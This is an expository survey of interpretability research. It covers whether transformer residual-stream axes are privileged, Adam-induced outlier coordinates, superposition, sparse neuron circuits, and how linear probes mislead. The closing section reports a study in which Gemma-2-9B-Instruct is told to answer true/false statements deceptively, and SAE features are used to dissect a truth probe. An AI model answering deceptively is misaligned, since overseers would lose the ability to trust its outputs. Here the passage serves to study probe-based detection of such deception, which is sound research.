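In an image network such as AlexNet, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately in almost every layer, so the design distinguishes the units' axes from other directions. A transformer applies such a function to its MLP neurons but not to its residual stream. Whether a tuning curve is informative therefore depends on where in the model a researcher records it.

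### Why a rotation leaves a transformer unchanged

Each component reads the residual stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. The reading matrix can absorb a rotation of the stream, just as the next layer's weights can absorb a rotation of a single layer's activity. The writing matrix has to rotate as well. Write r for the stream, R for the rotation, B for the writing matrix and m for what the component computes. Multiplying B by R gives

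Rr + (RB)m = R(r + Bm)

The component receives the same input as before, so it computes the same m. After it writes, the stream is a rotated copy of what it would have been, so the same reasoning applies to the next component. The last matrix, which turns the stream into logits, also cancels the rotation, so the model's output stays the same for every text. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) give this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* to explain why interpretability researchers expected the coordinates to have no special meaning.

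Normalisation makes the argument slightly more complicated. Besides rescaling the stream, it usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ:

xᵢ → gᵢxᵢ / √(average of all the x²)

A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change the denominator in RMSNorm. The gains act on single coordinates, but a researcher can multiply them into the reading matrix that follows and then rotate the axes without changing the model's output. An older version called LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which does depend on the axes. Gains could still matter during training, because they can scale up one coordinate by itself but not an arbitrary direction.

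As in image networks, the nonlinear function inside an MLP prevents the weights from absorbing a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* adds that this holds only if the network uses the nonlinearity. Suppose the function turns negative numbers into zero. If a neuron's input is positive on every text, the function never changes it, and the weights could absorb a rotation that mixed this neuron with others like it. If the input is sometimes negative, the neuron's output has a bend at zero, and no invertible linear map can remove the bend. A second network that matches the first up to a linear map, both before and after the function, must therefore have a neuron whose output bends in the same place.

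### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

The absorption argument shows that a transformer can work equally well in any rotated basis, but training might still favour some axes. Tim Dettmers found a sign of this in large transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream had values up to 20 times larger than any other. If a large feature lay along a random direction in d dimensions, each coordinate would hold only about 1/√d of it, so no single coordinate should stand out.

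Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, reproduced the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had outlying values. To avoid depending on a cut-off for what counts as an outlier, they also measured the kurtosis of the activity on each token, which is high when a few values are extreme:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − mean)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − mean)²]²

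If one of the 1,280 coordinates held all the activity, the kurtosis would be about 1,280. A random rotation would spread that activity over all the coordinates, and their values would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, although a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. The model's kurtosis values were far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activity.

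To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the average and uses a single gain for all coordinates, but the outliers remained. They also rotated a trained model by multiplying random rotations into its weights. The loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed, which suggested that the model didn't rely on its axes to limit rounding errors.

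Two further models had fixed rotations built in before training. One applied the same rotation whenever a layer read from the stream and reversed it whenever a layer wrote to it. This model learned as well as an ordinary one, but the outliers appeared in the axes the layers computed in, not in the stream's axes. The other model used a different rotation for every read and write, and only small traces of outliers appeared. The effect therefore seemed to build up when all the layers computed in the same axes.

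They ruled out other explanations and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error depends on that weight. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts.

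The direction of Adam's step depends on the axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount, so it moves along the direction (1, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83. Adam again changes both coordinates about equally, but on the original axes this step points along (1.41, 0). Gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

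Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam causes the outliers. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which also treats all directions alike. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent, it stayed near that value, but training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive for transformer language models in general, but one small model can't support that claim. They also don't explain how Adam makes features line up with the axes.

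Later work supports the general point that Adam depends on the axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues had not seen training get worse when they rotated the residual stream, possibly because rotating the parameters can also mix weights that their rotation kept separate.

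*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) examines a much simpler model, whose only weights are two matrices, U and V, multiplied as UVᵀ. Rotating both by Q leaves the product unchanged, since (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Gradient descent and some newer optimisers, including Muon and Shampoo, preserve this symmetry, but Adam doesn't. Transformers trained with Muon might therefore have less strongly privileged axes in the residual stream, which researchers could test as Caples and Neuhaus did.

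### More features than neurons

Outliers show that some coordinates are unusually large, but not that they have meanings. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which gave researchers another reason to doubt that single coordinates have meanings. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't all at right angles to each other.

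Two neurons can hold three features in this way if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. When only a is present, the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for b and c. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When a and b are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for a and b are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

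Features interfere less in a larger space. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A model can therefore represent far more than 4,096 features if it tolerates small errors.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron responds to all three features, and no rotation could give each feature its own axis, because there are only two axes. If language models work like this, researchers need to look for directions and allow for more directions than neurons. An SAE does this with its large dictionary. The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the idea of superposition. In early models that represented each word by one vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen".

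Superposition isn't the only possible explanation for neurons with mixed responses. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Cammarata (2026) proposes that many neurons only seem to have unrelated meanings, because they have generalised repeatedly from one pattern to related ones. Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would miss the connection.

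Even a neuron with several unrelated meanings can lie on a privileged axis. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 100 independent, equally variable features, and each neuron combines just two features in equal strength. Each neuron's activity then has a correlation of 0.71 with each of its two features. After a random rotation, every new axis combines all 100 features and typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with any one feature. Each original neuron is therefore much more informative about its two features than a random direction would be. De Varda and colleagues distinguish between an axis having a single meaning and being more informative than a random direction, and their experiments test for the second.

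### Comparing the axes of twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues studied the residual streams of 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama and the non-transformer Mamba. They used the matching procedure that Khosla's group had used for vision. It correlates each unit in a target system with the most similar coordinate of the model, before and after rotating the model's axes.

De Varda and colleagues first compared Pythia-160M, a small language model, with other language models on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the native axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. One comparison was with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. That correlation was higher than average, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other comparisons.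 The advantage of the native axes therefore doesn't depend on the two models sharing a design.

The second target was brain activity from people who read the same sentences in a scanner. The researchers selected small blocks of tissue in the brain's language areas that responded most consistently. In the first of two experiments, rotating the models' axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054, about 17%. In the second, it fell from 0.071 to 0.052, about 27%. All 12 models matched the brain data less well after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the data are noisy. Even the selected blocks had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13 with their own responses in another session.

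The native axes also matched linguistic properties better than random axes did. The properties included whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and how pleasant people found a word's meaning. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how people perceive things through their senses. The advantage did not appear in every model for every property; for ratings of emotion, for example, it appeared in nine of the 12 models.

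These results show that the native axes are better than random ones, but not how good they are. De Varda and colleagues therefore trained a rotation to match each target as closely as possible and tested it on new data. The table shows the average correlations when they included all the language-responsive tissue.

| Brain data | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
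| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes are only about a third of the way from random to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues report an even larger gap between the native axes and the best rotation for other language models and for linguistic properties. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are neither arbitrary nor the best available.

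For linguistic properties, the best rotation is a demanding standard to hold the native axes to. Any direction can become an axis of some rotation, so searching for the best rotation is much like training a probe to find the direction that best reveals a property. De Varda and colleagues also found one rotation that worked almost equally well for all 16 sets of linguistic tests, and they rightly take this as evidence that the gap isn't an artefact of fitting a new rotation to each set. But the 16 sets contain only 23 properties, and a stream with hundreds of coordinates has enough to give each property its own axis. The gap shows that most of this information doesn't lie on the native axes, but not that the model itself would work better in the other basis.

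Pairs of Pythia models with different seeds were compared at 29 points during training to find out whether the preference for native axes comes from the design or from training. Before training, the average advantage of native axes was 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, it had risen to between 0.009 and 0.017 in models of five sizes, and most of the increase came late. This fits the absorption argument, which gives no reason to expect a preference at the start.

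De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam could produce the preference through the MLPs. Adam separately adjusts each weight between an MLP neuron and a coordinate of the stream. If a coordinate comes to receive most of its input from a few neurons, it could inherit their tuning. Nobody has yet shown that the most privileged coordinates are those dominated by a few neurons.

### Random-looking rotations between models

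*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that independently trained models have residual stream bases that differ by a random rotation. The paper examines very small transformers trained on bracket sequences and nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds.

McCann trained an SAE on the stream of one model and applied it to another, where it reconstructed the activity worse than a constant average would. McCann then used a batch of activity from both models to find the rotation that best aligned one model's activity with the other's. After this rotation, the SAE worked almost as well as on its original model. The two models therefore seem to hold much the same information in different orientations.

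McCann's evidence that R is random includes its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis where it is. For d coordinates,

distance = √(2d − 2 × sum of R's diagonal entries)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation nearly cancel, so for Pythia-70m, which has 512 coordinates, the distance should be √1024 = 32. McCann's measurements are within 0.1% of this value.

But this test can't rule out shared axes. Two models could have the same features on their axes but number them differently, because nothing in training determines which feature becomes coordinate 1. The matrix that matches such models only reorders the axes. A random reordering leaves one axis in place on average, which makes the distance √1022 = 31.97, also within 0.1% of 32. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, with those of random rotations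 and found close agreement. But eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of axes, and those of a large random reordering are also spread almost evenly over the possible angles. It would be more informative to check the largest entry in each row of R, which would be 1 for a pure reordering. A typical entry of a random rotation with 512 coordinates is about 0.04.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model, and 98% of the directions in one dictionary had a reasonably close match in the other. This needs an explanation, because a random rotation should turn these directions too and so destroy the match.

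*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives better reason to think the orientation of the stream is largely free. Oskin trained models about the size of GPT-2 small and aligned two of them by the directions from which they read their output. The directions the models used for concepts in earlier layers were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would be. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the stream, and the models reached the same quality across 25 training runs with 13 different rotations.

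*Contravariance Theory* predicts that independently trained transformers will share axes inside their MLPs and have corresponding attention heads, but that their residual streams will match only up to a linear map. It argues that networks that solve a hard task with no redundant parts need corresponding nonlinear steps, but that the task does not force the coordinates of their residual streams to agree. These predictions depend on idealised conditions, and the paper leaves open how closely real networks meet them.

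Most of these findings are compatible. The task doesn't determine the orientation of the stream, so models trained from different seeds can have very different orientations. Adam or some other part of training could still make each coordinate match a coordinate in another model slightly better than a random direction would. That would produce the small advantage de Varda and colleagues found without contradicting a theory about what the task requires.

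The strict version of McCann's claim is harder to reconcile with De Varda and colleagues' result. If the rotations between models were exactly random, native axes would have no advantage on average. De Varda and colleagues measured that advantage directly, and one of their five model sizes matched that of McCann's Pythia models. Their evidence is stronger on this point because McCann's tests of randomness can barely detect a small advantage. Applying the matching procedure to McCann's nine models would be a simple way to check.

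The residual stream can have structure even if its orientation is free. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models and found that activity was organised around the direction that raises the score of the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with the predicted token and doesn't have to line up with any coordinate, so a tuning curve for a single coordinate could easily miss it.

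### Circuits made of MLP neurons

If the nonlinear function privileges MLP neurons, describing what an MLP does should take fewer neurons than directions of another kind. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

They used sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", after which the model should prefer "are" or "is". They wanted to find the smallest set of units that could preserve this preference, and gave each unit a score:

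score = change in the unit's activity between the two openings × effect of that activity on the preference

If a neuron's activity rises from 1 to 3 and each extra unit of activity adds 0.4 to the preference for "are", its score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The researchers kept the units with the highest scores and replaced the activity of the others with its average. They then measured how much of the preference survived:

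faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with everything ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit includes everything that matters.

Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. The neurons' activations come just after the nonlinear function, and the MLP's writing matrix then maps them to outputs in the coordinates of the residual stream. The difference in size is good evidence that the neuron axes are special, because the outputs carry what the neurons pass on to the rest of the model, but in a basis that the nonlinear function doesn't act on.

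With the usual way of estimating a unit's effect, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference with RelP, which treats the model as linear around a particular text by holding the factors in the model's nonlinear steps fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Tests on two Gemma models supported the conclusion.

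This weakens one reason for preferring SAEs, that neurons are too entangled to give small circuits. An SAE also leaves part of a model's activity unexplained, while neurons are the units the model computes with. However, the main experiment used only one set of SAEs, and a different set might give smaller circuits. The sentences also followed four fixed templates, and a small circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" doesn't show that neurons would give small circuits for less regular behaviour.

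Even a small circuit can contain neurons that are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues asked an instruction-following version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

The researchers then multiplied the activity of each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For five of the six groups, the change altered the model's first answer in a way that fitted the group's description. The exception was the group for the general idea of a state. They had chosen the neurons by hand, so these groups don't show how interpretable the other 234 neurons are.

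One neuron in the "say a capital" group provides better evidence about a single unit. Changing this neuron's activity alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about different cities. The neuron's description, which mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, roughly fits this effect.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* cites further evidence that neurons compute sparsely in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It also describes a study that found small sets of neurons that implement rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting whether a number falls in a range.

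### Where to draw a tuning curve

These results support single-neuron tuning curves in some parts of a language model more than in others.

| Where the researcher records | What could privilege the axes | Case for studying single units |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinear function | The function acts on each neuron separately | Good |
| Residual stream, including what MLPs and attention heads write to it | Training, probably through Adam | Weak |
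| Coordinates inside an attention head | Nothing in the basic design | Very weak |

The last row follows from another absorption argument. An attention head computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two vectors, q and k, coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves this sum unchanged, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation. They can also absorb a rotation of the vectors that carry information between tokens. The head as a whole is still a reasonable unit, because the model computes a separate attention pattern for each head, and a rotation that mixed heads would change those patterns.

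Researchers need to compare a residual-stream coordinate's tuning curve with those of random directions. Suppose the best of 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.3 with whether the subject is plural. Because the researcher picked the coordinate for its high correlation, the result is informative only if the best axis after a random rotation usually has a weaker one. If that axis usually does equally well, there is no reason to call the coordinate a plural neuron, and the researcher should look for a direction instead. De Varda and colleagues found that native coordinates have an advantage on average, but it was small enough that a particular coordinate might have none.

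This comparison matters less for MLP neurons, because their design already distinguishes their axes from other directions. But a tuning curve still shows only what a neuron responds to on the texts the researcher tried. The best evidence for the capital neuron came from changing its activity, which changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas".

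## Probes: information that can be read out and information that is used

Using a linear probe doesn't require assuming that single neurons or coordinates carry meaning, because the probe can read any direction in a layer's activity. But when people draw conclusions from probing, they often assume that the network uses whatever the probe can read.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The researcher labels a few thousand sentences as singular or plural, runs the model on them, and saves the layer's activity h for each one. A linear probe then computes

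score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and answers "plural" when the score is above zero. Training adjusts w and b until the answers match the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model's own weights alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

If singular and plural sentences are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. An accuracy of 95% shows that the layer's activity differs systematically between them, and that a weighted sum is enough to tell them apart. It doesn't show what causes the difference, because the plural sentences might also be longer or use different words. It also doesn't show whether later layers use the information, because the test doesn't involve them. Even a variable that the system does use, such as the clock signal in the microprocessor's activity, may explain little about what the system computes.

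### Decoding brain scans

Neuroscientists drew conclusions from decoders before interpretability researchers adopted the method. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains it with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer looks at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other while a scanner measures activity in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue. The researchers choose a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and train a linear classifier to predict the tilt from the region's voxel values. They hold back part of the data for testing and repeat the procedure until every part has served as the test set.

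Pattern analysis can reveal differences that disappear when researchers average over a region. If changing the tilt of a stimulus raises one voxel from 2 to 4 and lowers another from 4 to 2, the average stays at 3, but a classifier can separate the two cases perfectly. Haxby and colleagues used pattern analysis to show that activity in the visual pathway for objects distinguishes faces even when the analysis leaves out the fusiform face area.

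Many neuroscientists infer that the activity represents whatever they can decode from it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum". Its defenders point out that a linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, much as a single neuron could, so anything it reads should be in a form that the brain could use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers use any difference between the two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores.

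Their best evidence concerns visual motion. Most cells in the brain region V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A researcher who relied on decoding would wrongly conclude that V1 is more involved in processing motion than V5/MT+. Failed decoding can mislead too. Recordings from single neurons show that some face areas in monkeys strongly represent the identity of a face, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from scans of those areas.

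These problems are partly due to the scanners. A typical voxel is much too coarse to pick out the columns of cells that encode tilt in V1, and neuroscientists still disagree about why they can decode tilt from V1 at all. Researchers who study artificial networks avoid this difficulty because they can record every unit exactly, but their classifiers can still pick up any information that helps predict the label, whether or not the network uses it.

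Better recordings wouldn't reveal which code a system uses, either. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary forms of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because the two notations map systematically onto each other, so a decoder can succeed without sharing the system's notation.

Comparing decoding with behaviour can strengthen the inference. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes, and could decode a shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. The later area was the only one where decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones, which suggests that its information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because a region's activity can correlate with the information that drives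 behaviour without being the source of that information.

### A hidden state with two numbers

A probe can read information from a layer that the network doesn't use, as a small example shows. Suppose a network judges film reviews, and one of its layers holds two numbers. The first, h₁, measures how positive the review is. The second, h₂, is 1 if the review names the director and −1 if it doesn't. Later layers output "positive" whenever h₁ is above zero, and they don't use h₂.

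| Review | h₁ | h₂ | Network's output | Probe for "names the director" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, names the director | 3 | 1 | Positive | Yes |
| Warm, doesn't name the director | 2 | −1 | Positive | No |
| Harsh, names the director | −2 | 1 | Negative | Yes |
| Harsh, doesn't name the director | −3 | −1 | Negative | No |

A probe that reads h₂ is right every time, but replacing h₂ with any other number wouldn't change any output. The probe would be just as accurate if the later layers did depend on h₂, so its accuracy isn't evidence about whether they do.

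The weights of a probe can mislead as well. In another layer, let c be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let n measure the review's length. Suppose that

h₁ = c + n

h₂ = n

Then h₁ − h₂ = c, so a probe with weights of 1 and −1 reads positivity perfectly. h₂ contains only the length, but the probe gives it as much weight as h₁ because subtracting h₂ removes the length from h₁. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of where the concept is stored would wrongly conclude that h₂ stores positivity.

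A probe can also read a different concept from the one its designer intended. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so a probe that recognises words can predict the category even if the layer holds no separate information about grammar.

To deal with such correlations, they turned the probe around. Their "encoding probe" predicts a layer's activity from a set of known features, such as word meaning and grammar. They then leave out one kind of feature and see how much worse the prediction gets:

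unexplained variance = squared error of the prediction / total variation in the activity

In BERT, an early transformer for text, and in two speech models, leaving out grammar made predictions of the layers' activity worse, even with the word features still included. This is good evidence that the layers hold some grammatical information beyond the identity of the words. In the top layers of a speech model that Shen and colleagues had trained to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds, although those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in activity. They acknowledge that their method doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't show what the model uses.

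### Control tasks

Early critics of probing worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a non-transformer language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

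selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

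If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the layer as well as on the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting the model got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a task with random labels. The objection is reasonable because a layer that identifies every word also determines every word's random label. Control tasks are still a useful warning about powerful probes, but even a perfectly selective probe could read information that the network ignores.

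Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this possibility in 2021. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could still read linguistic properties that the networks didn't need for the task. In artificial datasets, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise. A network can therefore retain information that its task doesn't require.

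### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information, a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read the property from the network's activity, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none could read the property. Then they measured how much the network's predictions changed. The main finding, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Decodability is Not Causality*, is that a probe's performance need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

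Removing a direction carries assumptions of its own. Take the layer with h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, and remove the direction that the probe reads:

new h = h − (h·u)u, where u = (1, −1)/√2

Both coordinates are now n + c/2. The removal eliminated the difference between them, but it left half of c in h₁ and added half of c to h₂, which had none before. If half of the reviews of each kind have a length score of 0 and the other half have 3, a new probe can still classify 75% of them correctly.

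Removing a second direction would erase c completely, but it would also erase n, since the layer has only two dimensions. If later layers needed the length, the network's performance would fall, and a researcher might take this as proof that the network had used c. According to Tiwari and colleagues, later researchers concluded that a removal should erase the target property completely and leave unrelated information intact. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful control for general damage, but it can't detect harm to information that shares a direction with the target, as length does here.

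Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, encountered several of these problems in models trained on both images and text. They estimated the direction that separates a model's activity on text from its activity on images, removed it, and tested the model on text-only puzzles. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. The model was evidently using something along that direction for the navigation puzzles.

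BAGEL, another of the models, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe reading the corresponding direction in the understanding pathway reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on control tasks, so the damage was general.

In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the direction at first seemed to make no difference in any of 19 settings. Zhang and colleagues had estimated the direction from the model's table of token vectors or from artificial sequences. When they instead estimated it by running real images through the model in the normal way, they got a noticeably different direction, and removing it harmed navigation 33.2 points more than logic. The earlier result was a false negative, which the removal procedure itself would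 not have revealed. Self-repair could also hide the effect of removing the right direction.

### Counting objects in an image

A single network can contain information that is easy to decode but unused, and can use information that is hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on an empty background. The model reached 100% accuracy on unseen images. Along with the image patches, it processes an extra token, CLS, which collects information for the final answer.

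One study compared linear probes for the number of objects in an image with activation patching. In a typical test, one image had objects A and B, and another had only A. The researchers copied the activity at A from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although A looks the same in both images. The activity at A must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image.

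| Location | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who used only probes would have looked for the count in the final object patches, where it no longer affected the answer, and might have overlooked the middle ones. Decoding was weak in the middle layers, plausibly because the probe had to identify the exact count, while patching only had to shift the answer. In an example with four objects, patching the middle layers raised the answer from 1 to 2 or 3 but never restored it to 4. These patches seem to carry a rough signal about the count, which is enough to influence the model but too imprecise for the probe to decode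 the exact number.

Some of the other results are less surprising than they look. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier takes only the CLS token as input, so information in the object patches after the last layer can't affect the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, the object patches are still adding information to the CLS token. If so, later layers could correct a patched count, and the lack of an effect wouldn't prove that the count was useless. They present this account as preliminary, since they tested only one model on 20 pairs of images, though the pattern was consistent across the pairs.

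### Correct answers on trials the model got wrong

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model that has just given a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asked for the value of the first key. There were about 50 possible values.

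Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, often answered with the wrong value. The researchers trained a linear probe on those trials to read the correct value from the final layer of the residual stream. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right on 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 39.0%, 35.4% and 12.4% in the other three settings, which used more filler or assigned several values to the same key.

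They describe the gap in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let V be the correct value, H the model's internal state and Y its choice among the possible values. Then

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

The used information can't exceed the available information, because the model computes Y from H. With 50 equally likely values, complete information about V would be log 50 = 3.91 nats (a unit like the bit). In a setting where the model chose correctly 25.5% of the time, its choices carried at least 0.45 nats. The same formula applied to the probe's accuracy gives about 2.32 nats, which Karim and colleagues treat as a rough indication because the probe's data included only trials with errors.

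This is strong evidence that the correct value was available. The same kind of probe scored 1.9% on the model's initial token vectors, so it wasn't exploiting some pattern in the answers. The model could not use the information later on that trial, since only normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits come after the final layer. These steps are close to what a linear probe does, so a different output matrix could have produced many of the missing answers. But the evidence doesn't show that the model "knew" the answer, because the researchers had to train a new probe on labelled errors to extract it.

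In the same study, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400 trials at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Because the reminders supplied the answer again, this shows that the model could do the task when the answer was nearby, but not that it had started using the information it previously ignored.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Even when a probe finds a direction that a model uses, the probe's weights may not show which parts of that direction matter. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements, answering "False" to true ones and "True" to false ones.

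One study used an SAE to split the model's activity into 16,384 features. It ranked them first by how closely their directions matched the probe's, then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.61 expected by chance. The other 88 features that best matched the probe were not among the 100 with the strongest effect on the model's preference.

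Next they removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing groups of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random groups changed 1%. The model answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes don't reflect a general breakdown. Removing the features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did. Similarly, removing h₂ from the review-length layer would spoil the probe's reading without removing any information about positivity.

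The gap is smaller in a fairer test. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The comparison also favours the shared features because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. But that selection doesn't fully explain the result, since removing the features with the strongest estimated effects, chosen without regard to the probe, changed only 5.4% of answers.

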